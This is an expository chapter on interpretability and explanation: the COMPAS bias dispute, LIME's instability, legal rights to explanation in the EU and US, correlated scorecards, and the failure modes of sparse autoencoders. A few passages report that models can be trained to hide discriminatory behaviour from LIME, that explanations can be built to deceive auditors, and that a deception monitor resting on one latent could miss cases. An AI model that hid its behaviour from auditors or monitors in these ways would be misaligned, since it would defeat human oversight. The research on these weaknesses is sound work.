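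They also argue that ProPublica, by adjusting for age and criminal history in its regression, accepted them as fair grounds for a score and so should have adjusted the error rates for them too. This argument is about what counts as unfair and doesn't change the facts. A defendant wrongly rated as high risk faces the same consequences whether or not age explains the rating.

### When race has a coefficient of zero

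If ProPublica had known all 137 answers and the form of the formula, its regression could have reproduced the scores exactly, and the coefficient on race would have been zero. That zero would correctly describe the formula, but race could still play a part in who gets a high score. For example, one question is how hard it is for the defendant to find a job above minimum wage. Rudin and colleagues consider it a direct proxy for socioeconomic status, which can differ between racial groups.

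Deleting race from a model has a similarly limited effect. Suppose a model predicts arrests from race and neighbourhood, with coefficients of 0.3 and 0.2. Both variables are standardised, and their correlation is 0.6. If the two racial groups are equally large, race takes the values +1 and −1, and the groups' average predictions differ by 2 × (0.3 + 0.6 × 0.2) = 0.84. Removing race and refitting the model raises the coefficient on neighbourhood to 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.38. The average predictions still differ by 2 × 0.6 × 0.38 = 0.46, more than half the original gap. If the remaining variables together predicted race perfectly, the whole gap would remain.

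Developers can't always solve this by removing the proxies as well. Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018), in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, point out that a variable may be both a reasonable predictor of risk and a proxy for race. Prior misdemeanour convictions are an example, because arrest rates for minor and drug-related offences differ between racial groups by more than behaviour does. A single coefficient on prior convictions combines both roles. Fisher, Rudin and Dominici also warn against adjusting for too many variables when testing a score for bias. Adding a proxy to the regression tends to bring the race coefficient closer to zero without changing anyone's score.

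The problem is harder to detect when race is not recorded, because an auditor cannot tabulate error rates by race. *Tensions Between the Proxies of Human Values in AI* (Datta, Nissani and colleagues, 2022) argues that American rules against collecting demographic data on borrowers, which were meant to protect them, support discrimination in mortgage lending.

### The range of importance across near-best models

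Breiman observed that many models can predict almost equally well, so the importance of race in one surrogate may only reflect which model the analyst happened to choose. Fisher and colleagues therefore measure the importance of race across all of these models.

A model's reliance on a variable is its error after the variable is shuffled, divided by its ordinary error. This is permutation importance expressed as a ratio, and a value of 1 means that the model does not rely on the variable. Model class reliance extends this measure to every model of a chosen type whose error is no more than, say, 10% above that of a good reference model. It is the range from the lowest to the highest reliance among those models.

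The earlier example with effects of 0.5 and 0.4 and a noise variance of 0.23 shows what the range adds. For linear models with at most 10% more error than the best one, reliance on x₁ comes out as follows:

| Correlation between x₁ and x₂ | Best model | All near-best models |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.2 | 2.4 to 3.6 |
| 0.9 | 3.2 | 1.2 to 6.3 |

The best model has the same reliance in both rows, so that figure alone doesn't show the correlation. But at a correlation of 0.9, the near-best models include both 0.16x₁ + 0.74x₂ and 0.84x₁ + 0.06x₂. Someone who saw only one of these models would think the variable with the smaller coefficient was unimportant.

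Fisher and colleagues also define a conditional version, which shuffles x₁ only among cases with the same value of x₂. It measures how much a model relies on information in x₁ that x₂ doesn't provide. In the second row, the best model's reliance falls from 3.2 to 1.4 under this version. Shuffling this way also avoids impossible combinations of values. But when there are many variables, few cases match exactly, so estimating the conditional version requires further assumptions.

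They applied the main version to the COMPAS violence scores of 3,373 Black and white defendants in Broward County, using a flexible class of models that can follow curves. They fitted a reference model to 500 defendants, used the rest to calculate reliance, and allowed about 10% more error:

| Variables shuffled together | Reference model | All near-best models | 95% confidence interval for the range |
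|---|---|---|---|
| Race and sex | 1.09 | 1.00 to 1.56 | 1.00 to 1.73 |
| Age, prior offences and felony charge | 2.78 | 1.77 to 3.61 | 1.62 to 3.96 |

One near-best surrogate does not rely on race or sex, while shuffling race and sex could raise the error of another by as much as 56%. Every near-best surrogate relies on age, prior offences and the type of charge. Fisher and colleagues conclude that race and sex play at most a modest role in the score, and a smaller one than the other three variables.

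This range is a better summary than a single coefficient, but applying it to COMPAS itself requires assuming that at least one near-best surrogate relies on race, sex and their unrecorded proxies as much as COMPAS does. Nobody can check this without the formula. The range also combines race with sex, so it doesn't isolate race. Even a reliance of 1.00 would not rule out an influence of race through prior offences, which are counted in the other group of variables.

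### LIME: a sparse surrogate for one prediction

ProPublica's regression covers all defendants at once. A defendant may care more about why one particular score was high, and a complicated model may be roughly linear near a single case even if it is not linear overall. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, built on this idea with LIME, short for "local interpretable model-agnostic explanations". It works with any model that will return predictions:

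1. Make many altered copies of the case, for instance by deleting random words from a text.
2. Ask the model for its prediction on each copy.
3. Give more weight to copies that resemble the original case.
4. Use the lasso to select a small number of variables, such as five, that best account for the predictions.
5. Fit a weighted least-squares regression with only those variables, and report its coefficients.

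LIME can expose real faults in a model. Ribeiro and colleagues applied it to a model that distinguished messages about atheism from messages about Christianity with 94% accuracy. They found that one of its predictions rested on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which have nothing to do with either topic. "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those were about atheism, so the model had learned a quirk of the training data.

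Because the copies are random, two runs on the same case can give different explanations. *S-LIME* (2021) reports running LIME 100 times on one prediction of a random forest, with 1,000 artificial cases and five selected variables each time. Only three variables appeared in every explanation. The paper attributes the differences to the random sampling and adds that the lasso penalty makes spurious selections more likely.

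The variables near the cut-off are the most likely to change from run to run. Suppose the fifth and sixth most important variables have standardised coefficients of 0.10 and 0.08, and the linear fit leaves a variance of about 1 unexplained. With 1,000 uncorrelated artificial cases, each coefficient has a standard error of about 0.03, and the two variables swap places in about a third of runs. With 10,000 cases, they swap in about 8% of runs.

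A LIME user can always generate more cases, unlike a cancer researcher who is short of patients, but each case takes computing time because the model has to make a prediction for it. *BayLIME* (2020) notes that limiting the number of these predictions is the best way to speed LIME up, but makes its explanations even less consistent. *Statistical stability indices for LIME* (2020) proposes repeating the procedure and checking whether the explanations are statistically equal.

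Such a check detects random variation but not a poor choice of settings. Zhang, Song and colleagues (2019), in *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?*, generated data with eight variables and divided the data into six regions, each with three variables that determined the outcome. LIME often selected the variables that defined the regions instead of those that mattered for the case being explained. In one region, it selected the right three after the team drew the artificial cases from a range one tenth as wide. The variables LIME reports as important therefore depend on how widely it samples around the case.

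Another choice is whether the artificial cases keep the correlations between the inputs. For tabular data, LIME by default varies each variable independently, which removes them. The earlier least-squares model had coefficients of 2.79 and −2.21 on two variables whose correlation is 0.99. If LIME can report only one variable, it selects x₁ and gives it a coefficient of 2.79. If the artificial cases had the real correlation, the same procedure would give 2.79 − 0.99 × 2.21 = 0.60. The first number describes how the model's output changes when x₁ changes alone, and the second how it changes when x₂ moves with x₁. A reader who sees only "x₁" and a number can't tell which of these it means.

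Independent sampling also produces cases such as a 19-year-old with 25 previous convictions. A complicated model may never have been trained on a similar case, so its prediction can be almost arbitrary, but that prediction still affects LIME's coefficients. A developer could exploit this by building a model that detects artificial cases and makes fair predictions only for them. Datta and colleagues cite work showing that developers can train a model to hide discriminatory behaviour from LIME.

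Stable explanations can mislead too. Zhang and colleagues had no access to COMPAS, so they trained a random forest to imitate its risk labels, with race as one of the inputs. They then ran LIME 50 times on each of two high-risk defendants, and LIME consistently selected race, age, prior offences, juvenile felonies and days in jail. The researchers considered these explanations trustworthy and thought it probable that COMPAS uses demographic variables. COMPAS does use age, which is in its documented formula. But the result for race shows only that the random forest used it. The random forest could have used race as a proxy for the missing questions, and running LIME more often would not reveal that.

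### Replacing the surrogate with a readable model

These problems support Rudin's argument for using readable models instead of explaining secret ones. A surrogate that agrees with the original 90% of the time is wrong about one case in ten, and even perfect agreement on the scores would not prove that both models use the same variables.

Replacing COMPAS with a readable model does not seem to make predictions of new arrests less accurate. Rudin gives a list of three rules that is as accurate as COMPAS. It predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three. Anyone could check such a prediction. Rudin and colleagues describe Glenn Rodríguez, who was denied parole after an error on his COMPAS form. He found the error but could not show that it had affected his score, because the calculation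 was secret.

These are strong reasons to replace COMPAS, and the dispute over ProPublica's regression is one of them. With a published formula, nobody would have had to guess how it uses age or whether it uses race. The main obstacle, as Rudin points out, is that companies can profit from a secret formula but hardly from three rules that a judge could memorise.

Even when the formula is known, correlations in the world still cause problems. The three rules don't mention race, but they use age and prior offences, both of which are correlated with it. They would probably produce unequal error rates too, since the rule based on age alone does. Rudin and colleagues also found that adding race hardly changed how well models predicted new offences. Logistic regression was wrong in 33.0% of cases without race and 32.8% with it. A developer can therefore leave race out and lose almost no accuracy,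 but this could be because the other variables already contain the same information.

Readable models for the same task can also use different variables. *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (Rudin and Carlson, 2019) shows a small decision tree that uses age, prior offences and juvenile record, but not sex. The three rules predict that a 19-year-old man with no record will offend, whereas the tree does not consider his sex. Although both models are transparent, neither shows whether being male or having a juvenile record causes anyone to offend.

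Surrogates remain useful as long as courts use secret scores, because outsiders have no other way to examine the scores. Rudin suggests calling surrogates summaries of predictions instead of explanations. As a summary, ProPublica's coefficient means that Black defendants got higher scores than white defendants in the same age band with the same sex, charge, number of prior offences and later record. This is true of the people in the data, whatever the formula contains.

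## The right to an explanation and the transparency fallacy

An obvious remedy for someone like Glenn Rodríguez, who could not check how COMPAS had scored him, is a legal right to an explanation. European law has had something like this right since 1995, and the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, renewed it in 2016. Lilian Edwards and Michael Veale soon argued that the right would help few people and might make things worse. *Slave to the Algorithm?* (2017) sets out their full case, and *Enslaving the Algorithm* (2018) gives a shorter version that also covers newer laws. Edwards and Veale had complex machine-learning systems in mind, but much of their argument applies equally to a formula with five coefficients.

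### What the GDPR grants

The right rests on two articles. One of them, Article 22, lets people refuse to be subject to a decision that a machine makes alone, if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects. There are exceptions, for example when a contract requires such a decision or the person has consented to it. In those cases the organisation must let the person bring in a human, give their own view and contest the result. The article does not list an explanation among these safeguards. An explanation is mentioned only in Recital 71, which is part of the preamble, and lawyers usually treat recitals as an aid to interpretation, not as binding law.

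Article 15 gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in an automated decision. Edwards and Veale thought this the more promising of the two, but found it unclear what the right covers. It might require only a general description of the system, such as "high card debt lowers the score", or it might require the reasons for one person's result, such as "your card debt cost you 120 points".

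Both articles have gaps. The rights depend on a decision being fully automated, and few important decisions are. A judge who reads a risk score still makes the decision, at least on paper, so the rights hardly apply in criminal justice, policing or child protection, where people might want them most. It is also unclear which effects count as significant. Latanya Sweeney found that searching online for a name common among Black people was more likely to bring up an advert suggesting that the person had been arrested. Thousands of these adverts may harm a whole group even if each one has little effect on any individual. The GDPR covers only personal data, so it may not apply when a self-driving car injures someone if the car processed only data about traffic and road conditions. Companies can also object that an explanation would reveal trade secrets.

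### Why an explanation may not help

Edwards and Veale point out that even someone who has the right must first know about it, then ask, persist, understand the answer and mount a challenge, usually without legal aid. People in Europe could already request their personal data from companies, but mainly journalists and insiders used that right effectively. The 2018 article gives no figures for this, but the general point is hard to dispute. National data protection authorities, which are supposed to help, have too little money and few technical staff.

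The explanation may also fail to reveal what is wrong. Designers rarely program a bias deliberately, so the inputs and weights can look harmless, in a linear model as well as in a neural network. In the earlier example with race and neighbourhood, deleting race and refitting the model left more than half of the gap between the groups' average predictions. Someone who asked for an explanation of that model would learn that neighbourhood has a coefficient of 0.38. They would need everyone else's predictions to discover the gap, and an individual right to an explanation does not provide those.

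People also tend to learn why an algorithm rejected them only after the flat or the job has gone to somebody else.

Edwards and Veale conclude that the right could become a "transparency fallacy", an illusion of remedy that leaves people no better off. They compare it to consent to data collection, which was once a real protection for privacy. Online, consent now means clicking to accept a policy that hardly anyone reads and nobody can negotiate, and it mostly serves to justify what the company was going to do anyway. A right to an explanation could become just as ineffective if lawmakers treat the problem as solved and stop looking for other solutions.

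This argument about explanations is also a prediction about politics, and it could be wrong. Even if few people exercise the right, it may still discipline companies, because they have to be able to answer anyone who does. Edwards and Veale themselves want to keep the right as one tool among several.

### What they would do instead

Most of their proposals move the work from the individual to somebody with more time and data. The GDPR requires an organisation to assess the likely impact of risky processing before starting it. Draft guidance from European regulators called for an assessment if a system meets at least two of ten conditions. A credit scorecard would often qualify, because it scores individuals and may lead to an automatic decision with significant effects. These assessments are for builders and regulators, who need not publish them.

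Once a system is running, civil society groups could bring complaints. The GDPR requires every member state to let a group act for a person who asks it to. States may also choose to let groups act on their own initiative, so that victims would not have to notice the harm first. To do this well, groups would need access to models and training data. Courts have been reluctant to order that, so Edwards and Veale suggest secure depositories, modelled on the closed rooms where statistics offices let outside researchers analyse sensitive records.

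They are less hopeful about certificates and privacy seals. A company that sells seals depends on fees from its members and has little reason to punish them. One of the largest, TrustE, had a long history of overlooking its members' data breaches.

The depositories look like the most valuable of these ideas when variables are correlated, because an auditor with the training data could fit alternative models, check which variables stand in for others and compare results between groups. Even an honest letter to an applicant doesn't contain enough information for these checks.

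In their 2017 article, Edwards and Veale favour what they call pedagogical explanations, which come from a second model trained to imitate the first without access to its inner workings. They favour these because a company can keep its formula secret, but they are more optimistic than the evidence on surrogates allows. As the dispute over COMPAS showed, an imitation can match the scores and still use different variables. An applicant who received such an explanation could end up contesting a factor that the real model ignores.

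### What the law requires now

In February 2025 the EU's highest court removed some of the doubt about Article 15 in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (Court of Justice of the European Union, 2025). A mobile operator had refused a customer, CK, a phone contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet rated her as not creditworthy enough. When she asked how the agency had reached that rating, it told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting".

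That answer explains very little, even if the score is a simple sum. Suppose the score adds three standardised variables, each with a coefficient of 10. An applicant with values of −2, 0.5 and 0.5 loses 20 points on the first and gains 5 on each of the others. She can't tell from the equal coefficients that the first variable lowered her score.

An expert appointed by a court in Vienna thought that CK should get much more. She should receive at least her own data, the mathematical formula, the value that the agency had assigned to her for each factor, and the intervals within which different data receive the same value. The expert also wanted CK to get a list of scores that the same rule had produced in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check this information.

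According to the press release *Automated credit assessment* (Court of Justice of the European Union, 2025), the Court ruled that the organisation must describe the procedure it actually applied so that the person can understand which of their data it used, and how. It may also be appropriate to say how far different data would have changed the result. Merely handing over an algorithm is not enough, because it is not a concise and intelligible explanation. A bare list of coefficients is probably not enough either, although a short list comes closer to the standard than most algorithms do. If the organisation believes that the information contains trade secrets, it must give the information to the regulator or a court, which then weighs the interests on both sides. The Court held that EU law does not allow Austria's rule, which generally denied access in such cases.

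So people now have a right to an explanation of their own result, which Edwards and Veale could not take for granted. But the history of the case supports their other worry. An Austrian court decided in October 2019 that the agency had broken the law. CK then asked the city of Vienna to enforce that decision, and the city refused. More than five years after the first decision, the Court of Justice sent the case back to Vienna for judges there to finish. Hardly anyone would fight that long over €10 a month. Still, courts throughout the EU must now follow the ruling, so the next applicant starts from a better position.

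The EU's AI Act adds a second right, under which people can demand "clear and meaningful explanations" of the part an AI system played in a decision about them, and of the decision's main elements (AI Act Service Desk, *Article 86*). The system must be on a list of high-risk systems that includes credit scoring, and the decision must significantly affect the person in a way they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The decision need not be fully automated, which closes the largest gap in the GDPR. The right applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide it.

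The right to an explanation under Article 86 took effect on 2 August 2026, the AI Act's general starting date. But the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amendment adopted in July, delayed the rules for deciding which listed systems count as high-risk until 2 December 2027. The right is therefore formally in force before the definition it depends on. The amended law also exempts high-risk systems already in use by that date unless their design later changes significantly, though systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2030. Read literally, this exemption covers the duty to explain, so a bank that keeps its old scorecard may never owe anyone an explanation under Article 86, although it would still have to comply with the GDPR.

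How much the "main elements" must include is also open. The European consumer organisation BEUC, which campaigned for the article, argues that the explanation must enable people to challenge the decision effectively. The strongest reason for having the right at all is that people who know nothing about the grounds for a decision can't contest it, and the companies responsible escape scrutiny (BEUC, 2026).

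France went further for decisions by public bodies. Edwards and Veale describe a 2016 law and a 2017 decree that entitle people to the parameters of the calculation and, where appropriate, their weighting, as applied to their own case. For a linear model, this is close to a right to the coefficients. Edwards and Veale note that a court might find weights unhelpful when the inputs mean nothing to an ordinary person or when an old system cannot produce the weights. Correlation between the inputs can also make weights unhelpful, and this problem is harder to notice because the weights look clear.

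Americans have a narrower but much better established right. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing rule, Regulation B, a lender that refuses credit must state its specific, principal reasons. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's *Circular 2023-03* (2023) quotes the requirement that these reasons "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored", which a lender cannot meet by giving a plausible explanation for a typical applicant.

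In CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022), the bureau had already told lenders that they owe specific reasons even if a complicated algorithm makes these hard to identify. The CFPB withdrew that circular in May 2025, a month in which it revoked nearly 70 guidance documents, according to Morgan Lewis' *CFPB Guidance Tracker Rescinded & Remaining*. The withdrawal removed the agency's interpretation of the law but not the duty itself, which comes from the statute and the regulation.

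A 2026 change to Regulation B may matter more. The National Consumer Law Center reports that the regulation no longer recognises claims based on a practice's effects. Applicants could previously challenge a variable that disadvantaged one racial group without a good business reason, but to bring a claim under the regulation they must now prove that the lender intended to treat people differently. Refusal letters are poor evidence of intent, particularly when the model uses a correlated variable in place of race.

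### Two scorecards and one applicant

Edwards and Veale feared that a right to an explanation would achieve nothing. Their term "transparency fallacy" also fits a related problem they did not have in mind, in which an explanation is accurate but incomplete, and acting on it leaves the reader worse off. Correlated variables create this problem even if the lender is honest and the formula is simple.

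Suppose a lender can choose between two scorecards. Both use the share of their credit card limit that an applicant is using and the number of times they applied for credit in the past year. The lender approves anyone who scores 600 or more.

| | Scorecard A | Scorecard B |
|---|---|---|
| Starting points | 700 | 700 |
| Each percentage point of the card limit in use | −2 | −0.5 |
| Each credit application in the past year | −5 | −20 |
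| Average applicant: 30% in use, 3 applications | 625 | 625 |
| Refused applicant: 60% in use, 6 applications | 550 | 550 |

People who are short of money tend to run up their credit card balances and apply for more credit, so suppose the two variables have a correlation of 0.9, with standard deviations of 20 percentage points and 2 applications. The scores from the two scorecards then have a correlation of 0.96, and if the variables are roughly normally distributed, the scorecards disagree about only 8% of applicants. If both variables are equally correlated with repayment, the scorecards also predict repayment equally well, and the lender has no statistical reason to prefer either.

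The refused applicant gets the same 550 points from both, but different reasons. On scorecard A, her card balances cost her 120 points and her applications 30, so the lender's letter gives high balances as the principal reason. On scorecard B the figures are the other way round, and the letter blames the applications. Both letters accurately describe what the lender scored, as American law demands. Both could also include a true statement of the kind that the Court of Justice recommended, about which change in her data would have led to approval. But advice based on one card fails on the other:

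| What the applicant does | Score on A | Score on B |
|---|---|---|
| Pays her cards down to 35% of the limit | 600 | 562.5 |
| Waits until she has only 3 applications in the past year | 565 | 610 |
| Pays her cards down to 35% with a new loan, which takes a seventh application | 595 | 542.5 |

Even if she cleared her cards completely, scorecard B would give her only 580 points.

The problem is worse because lenders refit their models as new data come in, and a small change in the data can move weight from one correlated variable to another. She might receive a letter based on scorecard A, spend a year paying her credit cards down to 35%, and apply again after the lender has switched to scorecard B. Although the first letter was true when she got it, she could then be refused again, this time because of her credit applications.

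The last row of the table shows a different problem. The first letter describes what happens if her balances fall and everything else stays the same. But many people pay off cards by taking out a cheaper loan, which requires an application. If she does this, she falls just short of approval on scorecard A, and her score drops on scorecard B. Her two variables are correlated partly because of what people in her situation do, and the coefficient on one of them doesn't account for that.

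She can't learn from either letter whether following its advice would make her more likely to repay a loan. Perhaps losing her job led to both the high balances and the applications. Changing her habits might then raise her score without improving her finances. To find out, the lender would have to know what causes people to miss payments, which it can't learn from either set of coefficients.

### What people do with an explanation

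In the apartment-price experiments by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues, seeing the coefficients of a short model helped people to predict its output but not to correct its mistakes. A right to an explanation is based on the assumption that understanding a model helps people to catch its errors, and in these experiments it did not. A person fighting for a loan would probably look harder than these participants, who had nothing to lose. Since a simple note about an apartment's odd layout removed most of the problem, a refusal letter that points out which of an applicant's data are unusual may do more good than one with a full list of coefficients.

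An explanation can also make people trust a model that they should reject. In *How do I fool you?*, Lakkaraju and Bastani (2020) tested this with a model for bail decisions that relied on race and gender. They produced explanations that closely matched the model's decisions but replaced race and gender with correlated variables. Participants with legal training were far more willing to trust the model after seeing such an explanation than after seeing one that mentioned race and gender.

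An explanation can be accurate and still mislead. Suppose a model refuses everyone in one of two equally large groups and accepts everyone in the other. In the city where they live, 95% of the first group live in the northern districts, and 95% of the second group live elsewhere. The explanation "refused because of a northern address" then matches the model's decisions in 95% of cases. Anyone who judges explanations by how well they match the decisions would rate this one highly, even though it conceals the only variable the model uses.

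Lakkaraju and Bastani searched for misleading explanations on purpose, so their experiment does not show how common such explanations are. An honest analyst with data on group membership would notice at once that it matches the decisions perfectly. If nobody recorded the group, other variables can take its place in the explanation by accident. Outside auditors are often in this situation.

In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal and colleagues (2021) gave people recommendations from an AI system about as accurate as they were, on tasks such as judging whether a review is positive. Adding explanations did not improve the joint decisions further. It made people more likely to accept the recommendation, whether or not it was right.

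Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023) offer a more hopeful account in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*. They suspected that people ignore explanations when checking them is as much work as doing the task alone. In five studies, 731 participants tried to find the way out of a maze with help from a simulated AI. How much they overrelied on it depended on the difficulty of the task, the difficulty of the explanation and the money at stake. By this account, a short explanation is valuable if it makes errors easy to spot. A sparse formula helps the reader spot wrong arithmetic and wrong data, but not a missing correlated variable, because nothing in the formula shows that the variable was left out.

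These experiments tested people who were using a model, not people who had been refused something because of its output. The two groups have different motives, and someone who has just been denied a loan is unlikely to trust the lender too much. The results apply more directly to the bank clerk or judge who is supposed to provide the human check that the GDPR relies on.

### What a partial explanation can still do

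The best defence of partial explanations concerns errors in the data. Suppose that three of the applicant's six credit applications were made by someone else with the same name. On scorecard B, correcting the mistake raises her score to 610 and gets her the loan. The letter gives applications as the main reason, so she knows where to look. On scorecard A, the correction raises her score only to 565, and the letter directs her to her card balances, where a mistake would have mattered more. A faithful explanation therefore draws attention to the errors most likely to change the result. Correlation doesn't interfere with this, because the applicant needs to know only how the lender calculated her score, which is the kind of information Rodríguez lacked.

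Explanations can also reveal that a model uses something it should not. The expert in Vienna gave date of birth, address and sex as examples of the data that CK should see. If a letter showed that an applicant's sex had lowered her score, she would have grounds for a complaint, although she could not change that variable. But a non-zero coefficient on sex may sometimes correct for a distortion in another variable, as with the sensor that cancels a heartbeat, so the letter would be a better reason to ask why the model uses sex than to conclude that it should not. A letter that does not mention sex proves even less, since a correlated variable may carry the same information.

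Another reply is that sparse explanations do not have to be approximations. *Sparse and Faithful Explanations Without Sparse Models* (Sun et al., 2024) introduces the Sparse Explanation Value, which measures how many variables are needed to explain a single decision, even if the model uses many. For a refused applicant, one version counts the fewest variables that must be changed to reference values, such as those of an average applicant whom the model approves, to reverse the decision.

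The explanation is true by construction because it comes from the model's own output, not from a surrogate that imitates the model, as in LIME. Sun and colleagues found that many models have low sparse explanation values, meaning that a few features are enough to explain a decision, even when the models are not sparse overall. They also give methods for training models to have lower values without losing accuracy. Their work is a good answer to the complaint that short explanations must distort complicated models.

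The Sparse Explanation Value does not show which of two scorecards to believe. On scorecard A, changing the applicant's card use to the average of 30% gives her 610 points and a loan, while changing her number of applications to the average of 3 leaves her at 565. The value is therefore 1, and the variable that changes the decision is card use. On scorecard B the value is also 1, but the variable is the number of applications, and each explanation is perfectly faithful to its own scorecard.

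A lender could do better by checking its advice against other models that predict equally well. If the applicant pays her credit cards down to 40% and waits until she has only four applications in the past year, she scores exactly 600 on both scorecards, so the advice would still hold if the lender switched from one to the other. However, she has to change two things instead of one, and only somebody with the lender's data could have worked this out for her.

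## Language models: sparse features that depend on what occurs together

The lender's two scorecards shared the same input variables, card use and credit applications. But researchers who study which concepts a language model represents as it processes a text have to find the variables as well as the coefficients. They usually use a sparse autoencoder, which finds both at once, and the results depend on which concepts tend to occur together.

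### How a sparse autoencoder works

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each layer it represents every token as a long list of numbers, called its activity. A single number in the list rarely has a clear meaning. According to a common hypothesis, each concept corresponds to a direction, a fixed pattern across the whole list, and the model adds up the directions of the concepts that are present. At the token "Canada", the activity might be the sum of the directions for "country", "North America", "starts with C" and "noun". Because few concepts are present at once, their directions can overlap slightly, which lets the model represent more concepts than the list has numbers. Researchers call this superposition.

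A sparse autoencoder tries to undo the addition. It consists of thousands or even millions of units called latents, each with a direction of its own. For every token, an encoder computes how active each latent is, which for most of them is zero. A decoder then multiplies each direction by its activation and adds up the results. In the simplest version, training minimises the average over all tokens of

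‖x − Σᵢ aᵢdᵢ‖² + λ Σᵢ aᵢ

where x is the model's activity, dᵢ is the direction of latent i, and aᵢ is its activation, which cannot be negative. Other versions drop the penalty and fix the average number of active latents, known as L0.

If the directions were fixed, finding the activations for one token would be a lasso problem, with x as the outcome, the directions as input variables and the activations as coefficients. But training also sets the directions, using hundreds of millions of tokens.

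That changes which correlations matter. In the small simulations described below, the true directions are at right angles, which is the equivalent of uncorrelated input variables. A lasso that started from those directions would have no trouble beyond some shrinkage. The trouble comes from correlation across tokens. Some concepts turn up together more often than others, and training can lower the penalty or the error by building that pattern into the directions themselves. (In what follows, a feature is a concept that the model represents, and a latent is the unit that is supposed to capture it.)

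### Absorption

Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, explain the problem with the features "starts with S" and "short". Whenever the second is present, so is the first. Let s and t be their directions, each of length 1. The activity at the token "short" is then s + t, and at other words with S it is s plus whatever else those words involve. An autoencoder can represent this in two ways:

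| | Separate latents | Merged latents |
|---|---|---|
| Direction of latent 1 | s | s |
| Direction of latent 2 | t | s + t |
| Activations at other S-words | 1 and 0 | 1 and 0 |
| Activations at "short" | 1 and 1 | 0 and 1 |
| Penalty at "short" | 2λ | λ |

Both versions reconstruct the activity perfectly. In the merged version, the encoder tests for s − t when it computes latent 1, which gives 1 at other S-words and 1 − 1 = 0 at "short". If "short" makes up 1% of tokens and other S-words 9%, merging lowers the average penalty from 0.11λ to 0.10λ. Partial merging helps in proportion. If latent 2 takes over a share δ of the direction s, the average penalty is λ times

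p₁₁(2 − δ) + p₁₀

where p₁₁ is the share of tokens with both features and p₁₀ the share with only the general one. This is lowest at δ = 1, so training favours complete merging. Training software usually fixes the length of every direction at 1, which the formula ignores. The merged latent then needs an activation of √2, or 1.41, but that is still less than 2.

The irrelevant variable x₃ in Zhao and Yu's example entered the lasso's formula in the same way, by standing in for two variables with little more than the penalty for one. That variable was already in the data, but an autoencoder can construct such a combination itself.

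Chanin and colleagues call this absorption. Someone who looks at the words that activate latent 1 will see S-words and label it "starts with S", but the latent stays at zero for "short", even though the model represents the first letter of that word too.

In their simulation with four features and four latents, the autoencoder recovered every feature perfectly when the features occurred independently. Absorption appeared when one feature (the specific one) occurred only in the presence of another (the general one). Partial absorption still appeared when only 95% of the specific feature's occurrences coincided with the general one. The general latent then responded to the pair with an activation of 0.67 instead of 1.

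The same thing happens in real models. The team used Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google, and a public collection of autoencoders for it called Gemma Scope. In one of these autoencoders, latent 6510 identifies words that start with S fairly well, with an F1 score of 0.81 (the maximum is 1, and both misses and false alarms lower the score). But it does not activate on "short", where latent 1085, which responds to "short", "SHORT" and similar tokens, activates instead. The direction of latent 1085 contains only about a fifth as much of "starts with S" as latent 6510's does, but its activation is about five times as strong, so it contributes roughly the same amount.

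To check that the model relies on this contribution, the team asked it for the first letter of "short" and switched off one latent at a time. Switching off latent 1085 reduced the model's preference for the right letter far more than switching off any other. After they removed the "starts with S" component from latent 1085, switching off the latent no longer had a significant effect.

They found absorption in every autoencoder they tested, including hundreds of public ones, and found more of it in autoencoders with more latents or fewer active ones. Their count is probably too low, because it includes only cases where the general latent is completely inactive and one other latent clearly takes its place. Anyone can check a word's first letter, but nobody has a list of right answers for a concept such as deception, so a monitor that relied on a single latent could miss cases without anyone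 noticing.

### Too few latents

Absorption gets worse as an autoencoder gets wider, but Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025) found in *Feature Hedging* that using fewer latents causes a different error. When a feature has no latent of its own, parts of it end up in the latents of features correlated with it.

This is close to omitted-variable bias. Suppose there are two features but only one latent, which is active exactly when the first feature is present. The direction that reconstructs the activity best is then the average activity with the first feature minus the average activity without it. It contains the second feature to the extent that the second is more common in the presence of the first. The calculated shares can be compared with what Chanin and colleagues saw when they trained autoencoders with a single latent:

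| Second feature occurs with / without the first | Calculated share of the second feature | Trained latent |
|---|---|---|
| 20% / 20% | 0 | First feature only |
| 20% / 0% | 0.2 | Share of about a quarter |
| 20% / 10% | 0.1 | Some of the second feature, unless the penalty is heavy |
| 10% / 20% | −0.1 | Negative share, even with a heavier penalty |

The trained share in the second row is somewhat larger than the calculated one, probably because the encoder also picks up the second feature.

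Nobody knows the true features of a real language model, so the team measured hedging indirectly. They trained autoencoders on Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B, added 64 latents to each and continued training. Adding latents should not change old latents that are free of other features, but the old latents changed along the new directions by more than chance would explain. In one case the new latent responded to style sheets in web pages, and the old latent that changed most responded to "rel", an attribute that web pages use mainly to link to style sheets. The effect was much larger in autoencoders with 4,096 latents or fewer, but it did not disappear at any size up to 65,536.

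### Too few active latents

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025) argue in *Sparse but Wrong* that allowing the wrong number of latents to be active at once produces wrong features, although researchers usually treat this number as a free choice between a shorter description and a more accurate one. They simulated 50 correlated features, of which 11 were present on average. An autoencoder with 11 active latents learned all the features correctly. With 18, many latents were still correct, but with 5, every latent was a mixture of features.

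They then built an autoencoder from the true features, limited it to 5 active latents and compared its squared error with that of the trained one. The autoencoder built from the true features had an error of 4.88, while the trained one, whose latents were mixtures of features, had an error of 2.73. Because training minimises this error, it moves the autoencoder away from the true features, even if it starts with them. In a smaller simulation, this happened with a limit of 1.8 active latents, only slightly below the correct number of 2.

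Negative correlations cause the same problem with the opposite sign. Texts about French poetry seldom mention Harry Potter, so a latent for French poetry might come to include a small "not Harry Potter" component. Increasing that latent to steer the model would then also push the model in a direction that may not correspond to any concept.

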